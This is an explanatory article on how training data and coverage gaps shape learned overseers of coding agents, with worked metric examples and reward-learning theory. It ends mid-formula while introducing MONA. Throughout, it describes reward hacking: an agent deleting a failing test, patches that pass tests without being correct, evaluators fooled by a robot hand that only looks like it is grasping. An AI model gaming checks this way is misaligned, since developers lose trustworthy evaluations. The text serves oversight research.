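# How training data shapes learned judges of AI agents, and how well they judge unfamiliar behaviour

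## What a learned overseer is, and what its training data can leave out

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps. Given a bug report and a copy of the program, it opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the output, and finally submits a patch. The same agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so developers often add a second model to score the finished attempts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *SWE-RM*. It reads the whole record of an attempt and outputs one word, YES if the issue was solved or NO if it wasn't. If p(YES) and p(NO) are the probabilities the model gives to the two words, the score is p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO)), a number between 0 and 1.

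Such a model is called a learned overseer. An overseer is anything that scores an agent's behaviour, including a test suite or a person, and a learned one acquired its standard from examples. Papers also use the words verifier, critic and judge. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, to stop hopeless ones early, or to reward the agent during training. Sooner or later the overseer has to score behaviour unlike its examples, such as a newer agent's actions, work on an unfamiliar kind of program, or a shortcut that nobody had labelled. Whether its scores are still meaningful then depends a good deal on which examples it learned from.

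### Policies, trajectories and two kinds of score

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) defines it as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a coding agent, the situation is everything that has happened so far, from the bug report to the output of the last command. The policy is the language model together with the software that runs its commands, so replacing the model changes the policy even if the software stays the same.

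A trajectory is the record of one attempt. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, write it as τ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where x is the instruction, each a is an action and each o is the observation returned. Each trajectory has an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Trajectories can be long, and *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) cites a benchmark on which attempts run from 53 to 532 turns. A state-action sample is taken from a single step t of a trajectory and consists of the history up to that point, the action a_t and a label.

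A reward model is a learned overseer whose score is used to train an agent or choose among its attempts. An approval model scores an action by how good it looks in advance, regardless of the outcome. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a date library that rejects 29 February, and it proposes deleting the test for leap days. The remaining tests would all pass, so an overseer that had learned only to predict passing tests might score the deletion well. An approval model that had learned from competent programmers should give it a low score.

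The idea of scoring actions by approval comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action, given time to think it over, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Much of the thinking about advanced AI at the time instead assumed an agent that chose actions to achieve a goal. Christiano's later restatement, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, gives the rule as picking the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would on reflection consider a to be good. He expected mistakes to do less damage this way, because an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the fact, whereas one that follows a careless overseer's ratings may act carelessly but has no such reason. However, the overseer's understanding limits the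 agent. At chess, for example, it makes the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even when they aren't. Christiano was less comfortable with having the agent learn the ratings from labelled examples, though he later came to think that systems trained in roughly that way could work. An approval model learns ratings in this way. *MONA* (2025) has since made approval part of a training method, and its tests include a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox.

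### Five forms of training data

The records below are invented, and all of them concern the bug with 29 February.

| Form | Sample record |
|---|---|
| Labelled state-action sample | Situation: bug reproduced, date parser open. Action: delete the leap-day test. Label: −1 |
| Trajectory labelled by outcome | Bug report, 41 actions with their outputs, submitted patch. Label: passes the hidden tests |
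| Preference between two trajectories | Attempt P corrects the leap-year rule; attempt Q adds an exception for 2024. Label: P preferred |
| Written critique | Attempt Q, with the comment "The patch covers 2024 only. 29 February 2028 will still fail, and the agent never tried it." |
| Written rubric | "Accepts 29 February in every leap year (weight 3). Rejects it in other years (weight 2). Changes only the date parser (weight 1)." |

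State-action samples are expensive when people write the labels. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents as +1 (helpful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake. The annotators saw the complete trajectory, so their labels can reflect hindsight, and a developer who wants approval labels has to hide what came after the action. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) uses a fuller record, with the history, the first wrong action, a corrected action, a short reason and the type of error.

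Outcome labels are easier to produce, because a computer can run the tests. Hu and Chong started from an open collection of 258,000 trajectories, of which 155,000 passed and 103,000 failed. But one label covers the whole attempt, so an agent that deletes a test at step 12 and restores it at step 30 gets the same label as one that never touched the test.

For preferences, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) pairs two trajectories on the same task, with the same tools, and marks the better one by criteria such as planning quality and recovery from errors. The label does not record whether either attempt solved the task, so a pair can consist of two failures.

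Written critiques explain a verdict, while a bare label only states it. Hu and Chong gave a stronger model a passing and a failing attempt at the same issue and had it describe what each attempt did, where it went wrong and why it passed or failed. They used these critiques for 10,390 trajectories, 8.7% of their training data, and only test results for the rest. A critique can also be wrong in more ways than a label can. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to write feedback on code and found that they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

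A rubric breaks the judgement into items. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the program and writes the items, each with a weight w of 1, 2 or 3. A judging model then gives each item a mark s of 0 or 1, and the score is Σws / Σw. Attempt Q in the table fails the leap-year item and meets the other two, so it gets (2 + 1) / 6 = 0.5. The judging model receives this rubric as an instruction when it scores an attempt. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rubrics to make training labels. A language model marked about 150,000 stretches of real coding work for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request. Only 4% of the stretches had a label for whether the agent's code survived. A written principle, such as "never weaken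 a test in order to pass it", is more general than a rubric and applies to bugs that nobody had in mind when writing it. Critiques, reasons, principles and rubrics together make up language-based oversight data.

### Missing coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the kinds of behaviour that the overseer will later judge. Theorists measure it with the coverage coefficient.

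Some situations are missing or rare in the training data. Hu and Chong discarded trajectories longer than 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and those without a submitted patch, 16% of the collection in all. This filtering was reasonable, but an overseer trained on the remainder has no example of an agent that wandered for hundreds of steps or gave up. A training set made mostly of clean attempts is also likely to contain few of the states that follow an uncorrected mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks seldom recover from their first mistake and continue from a corrupted state to the end of the run.

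Training data can also leave out the behaviour of agents that were never sampled. Every trajectory in Hu and Chong's collection came from one language model in one software framework. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained its critic on data from two agents, then ran it alongside six. A different agent may give longer explanations, test in a different order, or fail in different ways. *OSReward* (2026), a test set for judges of agents that operate computers, therefore collects attempts from several language models.

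Training data can also leave out whole kinds of task, sometimes on purpose. *ToolPRMBench* draws on four sources of tool-use tasks and uses two of them, with 118 and 86 samples, only for testing. Omissions are easier to overlook when they result from data cleaning. Gill and colleagues ran each task ten times and dropped those on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since such tasks offer no contrast between success and failure. This filter suits their question, but it removes the bugs that the agent never fixed, which are among those a developer would most want to be warned about.

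Finally, the labels may leave out a type of failure. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a paper on failures in teams of agents, created this gap deliberately by withholding four failure types and training on the other ten. In the date example, if all the failed attempts in the overseer's training data were unfinished patches, the overseer has no label for an attempt that tampered with the tests. It will still give such an attempt a score between 0 and 1, with no sign that the score is a guess.

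These gaps overlap, since a new agent matters mainly for the new situations it reaches and the new ways it fails. But an old agent working on a familiar bug can also find a new shortcut, so a developer who has sampled every agent and every task may still miss some failures.

### Wrong labels

Training data can also include an example but label it wrongly, which is a different fault from leaving it out. If no patch in the data makes an exception for 2024, the data doesn't cover that behaviour. If hundreds do, and the tests never try another leap year, all of them are labelled "solved" and the overseer learns to score them highly. Adding more trajectories with the same tests strengthens the error. Random labelling mistakes do less harm than mistakes that recur on the same kind of behaviour, because with enough data the random ones tend to average out.

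Test results contain this kind of recurring mistake. *SWE-ABS* (2026) says that a correct patch must pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software issues, but that a passing patch may still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) recounts how people inspected 84 patches that had passed the tests for an older set of bugs and found 11 correct. The repair programs that wrote those patches could use the tests as they worked, which agents on SWE-bench cannot, so the proportion may differ for SWE-bench. Shum and colleagues point out that good patches can also fail, because tests from real projects are often too specific or unrelated to the issue.

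People make systematic errors too. Lang and Forré describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it, and gave positive feedback. More video from the same camera would have given them more chances to make the same mistake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves more generally that feedback from people who see only part of what happened can lead to a policy that looks better than it is.

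A developer also cannot find the false labels by studying the data more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers reinforcement learning in which an automatic check provides the reward and the training log contains no information about correctness except that check's verdicts. No monitoring program can use such a log to distinguish correct responses that passed from incorrect ones that passed. Fixing the problem requires information from outside the log, from better tests or a person who reads the patch. When the problem is missing coverage, adding correctly labelled examples of the missing kind can be enough.

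### Three measures, on ten trajectories

Data are off-distribution when they come from different agents, tasks or situations from those in the training data. An overseer's generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on data like its training data and on off-distribution data. The three common measures of performance can give conflicting results about the size of this gap. The example that follows ranks ten invented attempts by score, five at the leap-day bug (A1 to A5) and five at a time-zone bug (B1 to B5).

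| Attempt | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | solved |
| B1 | 0.90 | failed |
| A2 | 0.85 | solved |
| A3 | 0.75 | failed |
| A4 | 0.65 | solved |
| B2 | 0.55 | solved |
| B3 | 0.45 | failed |
| A5 | 0.35 | failed |
| B4 | 0.25 | solved |
| B5 | 0.15 | failed |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five successes and five failures make 25 success-failure pairs. A1 outscores all five failures, A2 outscores four, A4 and B2 outscore three each, and B4 outscores one. The success therefore scores higher in 16 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. Halving every score would not change this result, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

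Calibration error measures how accurate the scores are as probabilities. To calculate it, we group the attempts into bins by score, find the difference between each bin's average score and its success rate, and average these differences, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. With two bins, the six attempts above 0.5 have an average score of 0.775 and a success rate of 4/6, or 0.667, a difference of 0.108. The four below 0.5 have an average score of 0.30 and a success rate of 0.25, a difference of 0.05. The calibration error is (6 × 0.108 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.085. Five equal bins would give 0.165 on the same data, so figures from papers that use different bins are hard to compare. Halving the scores, which did not change AUROC, raises the two-bin error to about 0.21.

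Best-of-n selection means sampling n attempts at a task and keeping the one with the highest score. With n = 5, the overseer keeps A1, which solved the leap-day bug, and B1, which failed to solve the time-zone bug, for a success rate of 50%. Picking at random would succeed 60% of the time on the leap-day bug and 40% on the time-zone bug, which also averages 50%. The overseer's AUROC is well above chance, but it does no better than random picking here because one failure scored 0.90. On the time-zone bug, extra attempts lower the success rate from 40% with one attempt to 30% with three (averaged over all choices of three) and zero with all five.

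A best-of-n result should be compared with random choice and with an oracle overseer, which selects by the true answer. Raghavendra and colleagues report both comparisons for one small model that made 16 attempts per issue. Random choice solved 22.6% of issues, the rubric 40.6% and the oracle 51.4%, so the rubric achieved about five-eighths of the possible improvement over random choice. The choice of measure matters in real experiments too. Shum and colleagues found two overseers whose best-of-n gains were nearly equal, at 4.7% and 4.5%, but whose AUROC differed by 0.095.

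Even AUROC can be computed in different ways. Shum and colleagues pool all attempts at all tasks, so many pairs compare a success on one bug with a failure on another. An overseer can then raise its score just by telling easy bugs from hard ones. Gill and colleagues compute AUROC within each task and then average. In the table above, 13 of the 25 pairs compare attempts at different bugs. AUROC is 5/6 within the leap-day bug and 3/6 within the time-zone bug, the same as guessing.

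### When a lower number does not mean worse judgement

An overseer that loses 0.12 of AUROC when it moves to a new kind of task may do so simply because the new tasks are harder to judge. Gill and colleagues fitted separate classifiers to each task, using labelled attempts by the same agent at that task, so neither the agent nor the task was new to the classifiers when they were tested. Even so, the best of these reached about 0.92, averaged over three agents, on a benchmark of customer-service tasks and only about 0.80 on a benchmark of simulated medical diagnosis, a difference of 0.12.

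A change in the agent's success rate distorts other measures. If the overseer in the table accepts every attempt that scores above 0.5, it accepts four of the five successes and two of the five failures. Its precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, is 4/6, or 67%. Suppose a weaker agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 20, and the overseer still accepts 80% of successes and 40% of failures. It then accepts 16 successes and 32 failures, and its precision drops to 33%. AUROC would not change if the scores of successes and of failures were each distributed as before. Calibration error would generally change, because a smaller share of the attempts at each score would be successes.

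The same trap can also hide a failure. Wang and colleagues trained a critic only on benchmark trajectories and applied it to real users' work. They measured success in two ways, by whether the project merged the change and by whether the agent's code survived in the final version. AUROC was 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival, no better than guessing. But F1, a common summary equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.85 and 0.70. Recall, the share of successes that the critic accepts, was 1.00 in both cases because the critic accepted nearly everything. Precision therefore equalled the success rate, 0.75 for merges and 0.54 for survival, which gives the reported F1 scores to within rounding. Someone who read only F1 would have concluded that the critic worked, and that it worked better on merges.

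*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a rise in a model's error into three parts, which come from harder examples of a familiar kind, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and examples that were rare or absent in training. Only the third part is missing coverage. The second, which *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) calls concept shift, fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for their critic, which is that passing a benchmark's tests and writing code that a project keeps are different kinds of success. To isolate coverage, an experimenter can hold the tasks fixed and change only the agent, or train a second overseer on the new data and use its score as the attainable level.

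## What theory says about missing data

Theorists have derived limits on the error that gaps in training data can cause, mostly for reward models that learn from preferences between two trajectories. In a typical bound, the error on new behaviour is at most the error on the training data multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which grows as the new behaviour becomes rarer in the data. If the data leave out a behaviour altogether, the coefficient can be infinite, in which case the bound provides no guarantee.

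### From choices to rewards

Most of this work assumes a formula for how people choose. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) assume that every trajectory τ has a true reward r*(τ), and that a person comparing τ₁ with τ₀ prefers τ₁ with probability Φ(r*(τ₁) − r*(τ₀)), where Φ is an increasing function. The usual choice is Φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, a person picks each of two trajectories half the time if their rewards are equal, the better one 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and the better one 99.3% of the time if they differ by 5. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

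Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether any patch is good in absolute terms. The size of a difference is also hard to estimate when choices are nearly unanimous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the patch with the higher reward is chosen 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6. Zhan and colleagues account for this with a factor κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of Φ over the possible range of differences. For the Bradley-Terry model, κ is about 5 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between 0 and 5.

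People may not choose the way a preference model assumes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* that a guarantee built on the wrong preference model may not hold. Their method turns each comparison into a linear constraint on the rewards and assumes no formula for how people choose.

### The concentrability coefficient

Suppose a reward model fits its training comparisons well, and a developer wants to know whether it can judge one particular policy, the target. For any two trajectories τ and τ′, let e be the true difference in reward minus the predicted difference:

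e(τ, τ′) = [r*(τ) − r*(τ′)] − [r(τ) − r(τ′)]

Zhan and colleagues define the single-policy concentrability coefficient as

C = max over r of ( average of e on the target policy ) / √( average of e² on the training pairs )

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, τ comes from the target policy and τ′ from a fixed reference, usually the policy that produced one side of the training pairs. The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. The numerator keeps its sign, so it counts only errors that make the target look worse than it is. (Overrating some other policy is dangerous too, but their algorithm deals with that separately, by a method explained below.) The denominator is the root-mean-square error on the training pairs. The maximum runs over every reward function that the model could represent, so C describes the worst of them: the one that does most badly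 on the target for a given error on the data.

The choice of reward functions matters as much as the data. Suppose the reward must be a linear function of the share of leap years that a patch handles correctly. The training pairs compare patches that handle half the leap years with patches that handle none, and the target policy writes patches that handle all of them. If the slope is wrong by d, the error is d/2 on each training pair and d on the target, so C is 2 even though the data contain no fully correct patch. But if the model can represent any function, it can fit the training pairs perfectly and still give the fully correct patch any score, so C is infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example with three responses to show how training can raise the probability of the best response even when the data don't include it.

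The coefficient enters a bound on regret, which is the true value of the target policy minus that of the policy the algorithm returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ √( c · C² · κ² · log(M/δ) / N )

where N is the number of comparisons, M measures the size of the set of reward functions, and c is a constant. Doubling C means that the developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions the model can represent. In the leap-year example, that fails if the last few leap years are worth far more than the first few, and the extrapolation from half to all may then be badly wrong.

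Long trajectories make coverage harder. If each action in a 41-action trajectory is half as common in the data as under the target policy, the whole trajectory is about 2.2 trillion (2⁴¹) times less common. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of single steps isn't enough when people compare whole trajectories. On some tasks, every learning method falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount no matter how many comparisons it has, even if the true reward is the sum of single-step rewards.

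Later work has softened this result. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for trajectory preferences that depends on the coverage of state-action pairs and on constants for how well the preferences identify the rewards. It also cites a 2025 result on outcome labels, in which a regression estimates the reward for each step from the label for the whole attempt. How well this works also depends on step-level coverage. Learning from outcomes may still be intractable if the objective is more complicated than a sum over steps.

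Labels on single actions avoid the problem in another way. Zhan and colleagues also analyse the case where people compare two actions in the same situation, and there the coefficient involves only situations and actions. The data have to include the situations that the best policy reaches and the actions it takes there, and the alternatives shown to the labeller have to span all the available actions. A developer can choose the alternatives but has less control over which situations turn up. But the analysis needs a stronger assumption about people, which is that the labeller's choice reflects how well each action would turn out if the agent acted optimally from then on.

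### Three actions, one of them missing

Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the training data compare only A with B. A reward model that scores A at 1 and B at 0 predicts the choices exactly, so it has no training error whatever score it gives C. If it gives C a score of 5, an agent trained to maximise its scores would favour C over A, even though A has the higher true reward.

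The starting policy picks A and B 49.5% of the time each, and C 1% of the time. Developers usually train a language model with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that the new policy π takes, where π₀ is the starting policy. Training therefore maximises

Σ π(a) [ r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) ]

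subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) has the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the closed form that Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, write as

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β)

which is a formula that robotics researchers have also used to predict failures. With β = 1, A gets 0.495 × e = 1.346, B gets 0.495, and C gets 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.484. Dividing by their sum, 3.325, gives 40% for A, 15% for B and 45% for C. With the true rewards, C would get only 0.01 and A would end up at 73%. The average true reward started at 0.495 and training has lowered it to 0.40, so the agent would have done better with no training at all.

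The weight of the penalty decides how far the error spreads:

| Penalty weight β | A, learned scores | C, learned scores | A, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 9% | 62% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 88% |

A weak penalty is best if the scores are right and worst if they are wrong, and the training data don't show which. Best-of-n selection has the same weakness because the overseer keeps C whenever it appears in the sample. C appears in 15% of samples of 16 attempts and 63% of samples of 100.

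Could the developer have avoided this by collecting the data from the starting policy, which does take action C now and then? With 100 sampled actions, there is still a 37% chance that C never appears. If the data do include C at its natural rate of 1%, and the model still scores it at 5, the mean squared error on the data is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting mistake in the new policy's value by

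√( average of (π/π₀)² on the training data ) × √( mean squared error on the training data )

where the first factor is their coverage coefficient. Here it is 4.51 and the second is 0.5, so the bound is 2.25. The true mistake is 0.446 × 5 = 2.23. The bound is almost exact because the error lies entirely on the action whose probability grew most. (Tang and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1, but the inequality holds on any scale.) If the data can't include C, π/π₀ has no finite value for that action and the bound is void.

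Tang and colleagues also show that their coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for new prompts and one for the new policy. Suppose time-zone bugs make up 10% of the training tasks but half of the later ones. The factor for prompts is then √(0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9) = 1.67. If the policy has also changed as much as the one above, the product is about 7.5. So a new agent on a new mix of tasks can be much harder to judge than either change alone would suggest.

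### Global and partial coverage

How much the data must cover also depends on the training method. Song and colleagues compare online methods with offline contrastive ones. Online methods fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use it to score responses the agent generates and adjust the agent accordingly. Offline contrastive methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the separate reward model and directly raise the probability of preferred responses. The policy then also serves as the reward model, with a score for response y of β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant.

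Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods need global coverage for any guarantee, while partial coverage is enough for online methods. Global coverage means that no policy can make any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is in the data. Partial coverage, as they define it, requires this only for policies within some KL divergence of the starting policy.

Their counterexample also has three responses, and the starting policy never gives the third. Suppose β = 1 and DPO's scores for the first two are each too low by 0.1. The learned policy then gives each of them e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should, and the remaining 10% goes to the third response. This error can't show up in the comparisons, which involve only the first two. Because the starting policy gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the learned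 policy's penalised value is minus infinity.

An online method would generate the third response during training and incur the penalty for it. Song and colleagues show that this keeps the agent near its starting policy. The trained policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the starting policy, which incurs no penalty. If all scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy can gain at most 2R in score, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Without a limit on the scores, this argument fails because a reward model could score the unseen response high enough to outweigh any penalty. Song and colleagues consider the limit realistic, since developers commonly clip or normalise scores. They see no equally natural limit for DPO, because log(π/π₀) can grow indefinitely as π₀ approaches zero.

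In the three-action example, clipping every score at 1 would hold C to about 1.5% and let A reach 72%. Clipping works this well only because the true rewards have a known maximum of 1. A limit of 5 would change nothing. A small KL divergence also protects less than it might seem to. In the original example it is only about 1.4, yet C has become 45 times as likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such an increase can be exponential in the KL divergence, so they have to assume partial coverage rather than derive it.

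The minus infinity in their counterexample is a little artificial too. Language models give every response some probability, as Huang and colleagues note, so in practice the ratio is enormous rather than infinite. But an experiment by Song and colleagues on summarising online posts fits the explanation. They added to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the comparison summaries rose from 44% to 50.5%.

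Global coverage is still a common assumption. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes that the same limit on the ratio holds for every candidate policy, and argues that this is reasonable because training usually refines a strong starting model and the candidates stay close to it. That argument seems fair for a chatbot learning a better tone, but it is less convincing for an agent learning to solve bugs it could never solve before.

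### Data from poor policies

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) say in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* that if the data contain only trajectories from poor policies, there is no guarantee that the learned reward model will recognise those of a good policy, because it never saw any in training. Suppose every attempt in the data either left the leap-day bug alone or added an exception for one year. The overseer can learn that the exception is better, but the comparisons don't determine how it should score a patch that corrects the rule.

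Chang and colleagues offer the remark as an intuition alongside their assumptions. The theorem that follows requires the data to cover the good policy at the level of whole trajectories, a requirement they justify with lower bounds from Zhan and colleagues. Those bounds show that a guarantee is impossible in general without such coverage, which is a weaker claim than that recognition is impossible. In the straight-line example above, the overseer learned to rank fully correct patches from data that had none.

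Their theorem also requires the data to cover the policies that the agent passes through during training. It multiplies the reward model's error by √C₁ + √C₂, where C₁ measures how poorly the data cover the good policy and C₂ how poorly they cover all the policies within reach of the starting policy. Longer training or a weaker penalty brings the agent closer to the best score, but also lets it move further from the starting policy, which increases C₂. Their algorithm limits the problem by starting much of the agent's practice from situations in the data.

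Data from good policies are more useful, though good results don't ensure coverage either. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.99. A policy that always takes the second loses almost nothing, yet its data never include the first. Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty rules this out. Under the penalty, the best policy is spread over several actions, so a policy that never tries one of them has a lower penalised value. The closer a policy comes to the best penalised value, the better its data cover the best policy. But the constant in their bound grows roughly like e^(2R/β). With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, it is nearly 500 million, so the guarantee is weak unless the penalty is strong or the policy is already extremely close to the best.

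### Pessimistic estimates

If the data can't determine the score of an unfamiliar action, one remedy is to use a pessimistic estimate. This lowers the score where data are thin, so that an action gets a high score only when there is evidence for it.

Zhan and colleagues do this by keeping every reward function that explains the recorded choices nearly as well as the best one does. Their algorithm then looks for the policy whose value relative to the reference is highest in the worst case, meaning under the function least favourable to that policy. In the three-action example, all the functions that fit the data put A ahead of B by 1. Some put C at 5, but others put it below B. A's worst case is therefore better than C's, so the algorithm chooses A. The method needs the data to cover only a single target policy, because overrated actions do no harm when some other function in the set rates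 them low. The only remaining danger is that the worst case underrates the target. The search is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation, but Song and colleagues consider the method impractical for large language models.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that a KL penalty, which discourages unfamiliar behaviour, is not enough to protect against missing data. In the paper's example, the best of three actions makes up more than half of the data and a poor action appears only once. If the true rewards differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model still gives the poor action a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, DPO and several related methods raise its probability as though the label were trustworthy. However much data there is, there is at least a 10% chance that the final policy falls short of the best available one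 by more than 0.15, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The penalty fails here because it measures distance from the starting policy, which may often take an action that the data hardly cover. Developers routinely create this mismatch when they reuse comparisons from other models.

Pessimism also has drawbacks. Rashidinejad and Tian describe the opposite error, in which a good action appears rarely, loses its few comparisons by chance, and becomes less likely after training than before. Lowering the scores of rare actions does not correct this. An overseer that scores unfamiliar patches lower will mark down both a new shortcut that tampers with the tests and a correct fix of a kind absent from its training data. The usual guarantee for pessimistic methods is only that the agent will do about as well as the best policy that the data cover.

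*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n selection, adding a second score for how typical each response is. Among responses with high rewards and low typicality, the researchers found many incorrect ones whose rewards came from accidental patterns in the training data. They also found well-formed, typical responses with low rewards. Kim and colleagues use a simpler rule in the part of their method that learns from expert demonstrations, setting the reward to zero wherever there are no data. Their rewards run from −1 to 1, so zero is neutral rather than pessimistic, and an unseen action would still outrank any action with a negative score.

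### Distance to the nearest training task

Ratios of probabilities treat all missing behaviour alike. A time-zone bug and a medical diagnosis are equally absent from a set of leap-day bugs, although the time-zone bug is obviously closer. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use distance instead. Their bound is

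regret on a new task ≤ training error + 2L × distance to the nearest training task

where the training error is the largest regret on any training task. L limits how fast any policy's value can change as the task changes. The factor of 2 arises because the proof moves to the nearest training task and back. The best policy for the new task can lose at most L × distance on the way there, and the trained policy can lose at most the same amount on the way back.

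Hidaoui and colleagues proved this for policies, not for overseers. Their experiments used teams of simulated agents in four environments, including a robotic warehouse. Training on several tasks instead of one improved performance on unseen tasks 3.2-fold on average. In the warehouse, more data from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly helped on new ones. Both results fit the bound, since only adding a training task can reduce the distance from an unseen task to the nearest training task. The fit is loose, however, because they can't compute that distance and instead use a hand-made description of each task, such as the number of agents and shelves.

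An equivalent bound for an overseer would require its accuracy to change smoothly from task to task. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that their smoothness assumption may fail where small changes to a task abruptly alter its structure. This seems likely in software, where two projects can have almost identical bug reports but only one has tests that catch a shortcut.

### What the bounds cannot settle

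Developers can rarely calculate any of these coefficients for a neural network. Zhan and colleagues' coefficient requires a search over every function the network can represent. It also requires the true reward, and a developer who had that wouldn't need a learned overseer. Tang and colleagues' version avoids the search, but it requires the probability of each response under the mix of policies that produced the data, and that mix is often unknown. It also requires the mean squared error against the true reward, which they say usually can't be determined from preference labels.

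The formulas for statistical confidence have similar limits. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) cautions that its confidence bound does not automatically apply to neural reward models with more parameters than the data can determine. It adds that if the model cannot represent the true reward, some error may remain however many preferences the developer collects. Even data that include every possible response can have too few informative comparisons for a useful guarantee. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the data cover the relevant features, and warns that ignoring a mismatch between the true reward and what the model can represent could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

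The bounds also describe the worst case. In the three-action example, a model that scores C at 5 and a model that scores it at 0 both fit the data perfectly. The theory shows that the first is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it. For a language model, that likelihood depends heavily on pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned to predict large amounts of text. A model pretrained on thousands of discussions between programmers may give a low score to deleting a test, even with no labelled examples of that action. Some of the theory includes pretraining indirectly, by treating the model's internal features as fixed and learning only a linear score on top of them, as the paper on privacy does. It then assumes that those features separate a good unseen action from a bad one. The worst-case coefficient is identical for two networks of the same design, one pretrained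 and one with random starting weights, and only a test on the missing behaviour can show the difference between them.

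## A gridworld test of learned approval

In a small simulated world, a researcher can calculate how good every action is in every situation and compare an overseer's scores with the exact answer. Camera Dropbox is one such world, a 16-square grid in which an agent pushes boxes. Researchers at Google DeepMind used it in *MONA* to test a training method that relies on an overseer's approval, which they computed from the rules of the grid. In March 2026, a researcher outside their team replaced the computed approval with scores from an overseer that had learned from examples. The agent trained with the learned overseer never cheated, but it seldom did the task.

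### Short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its developer would not want. The hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

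r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

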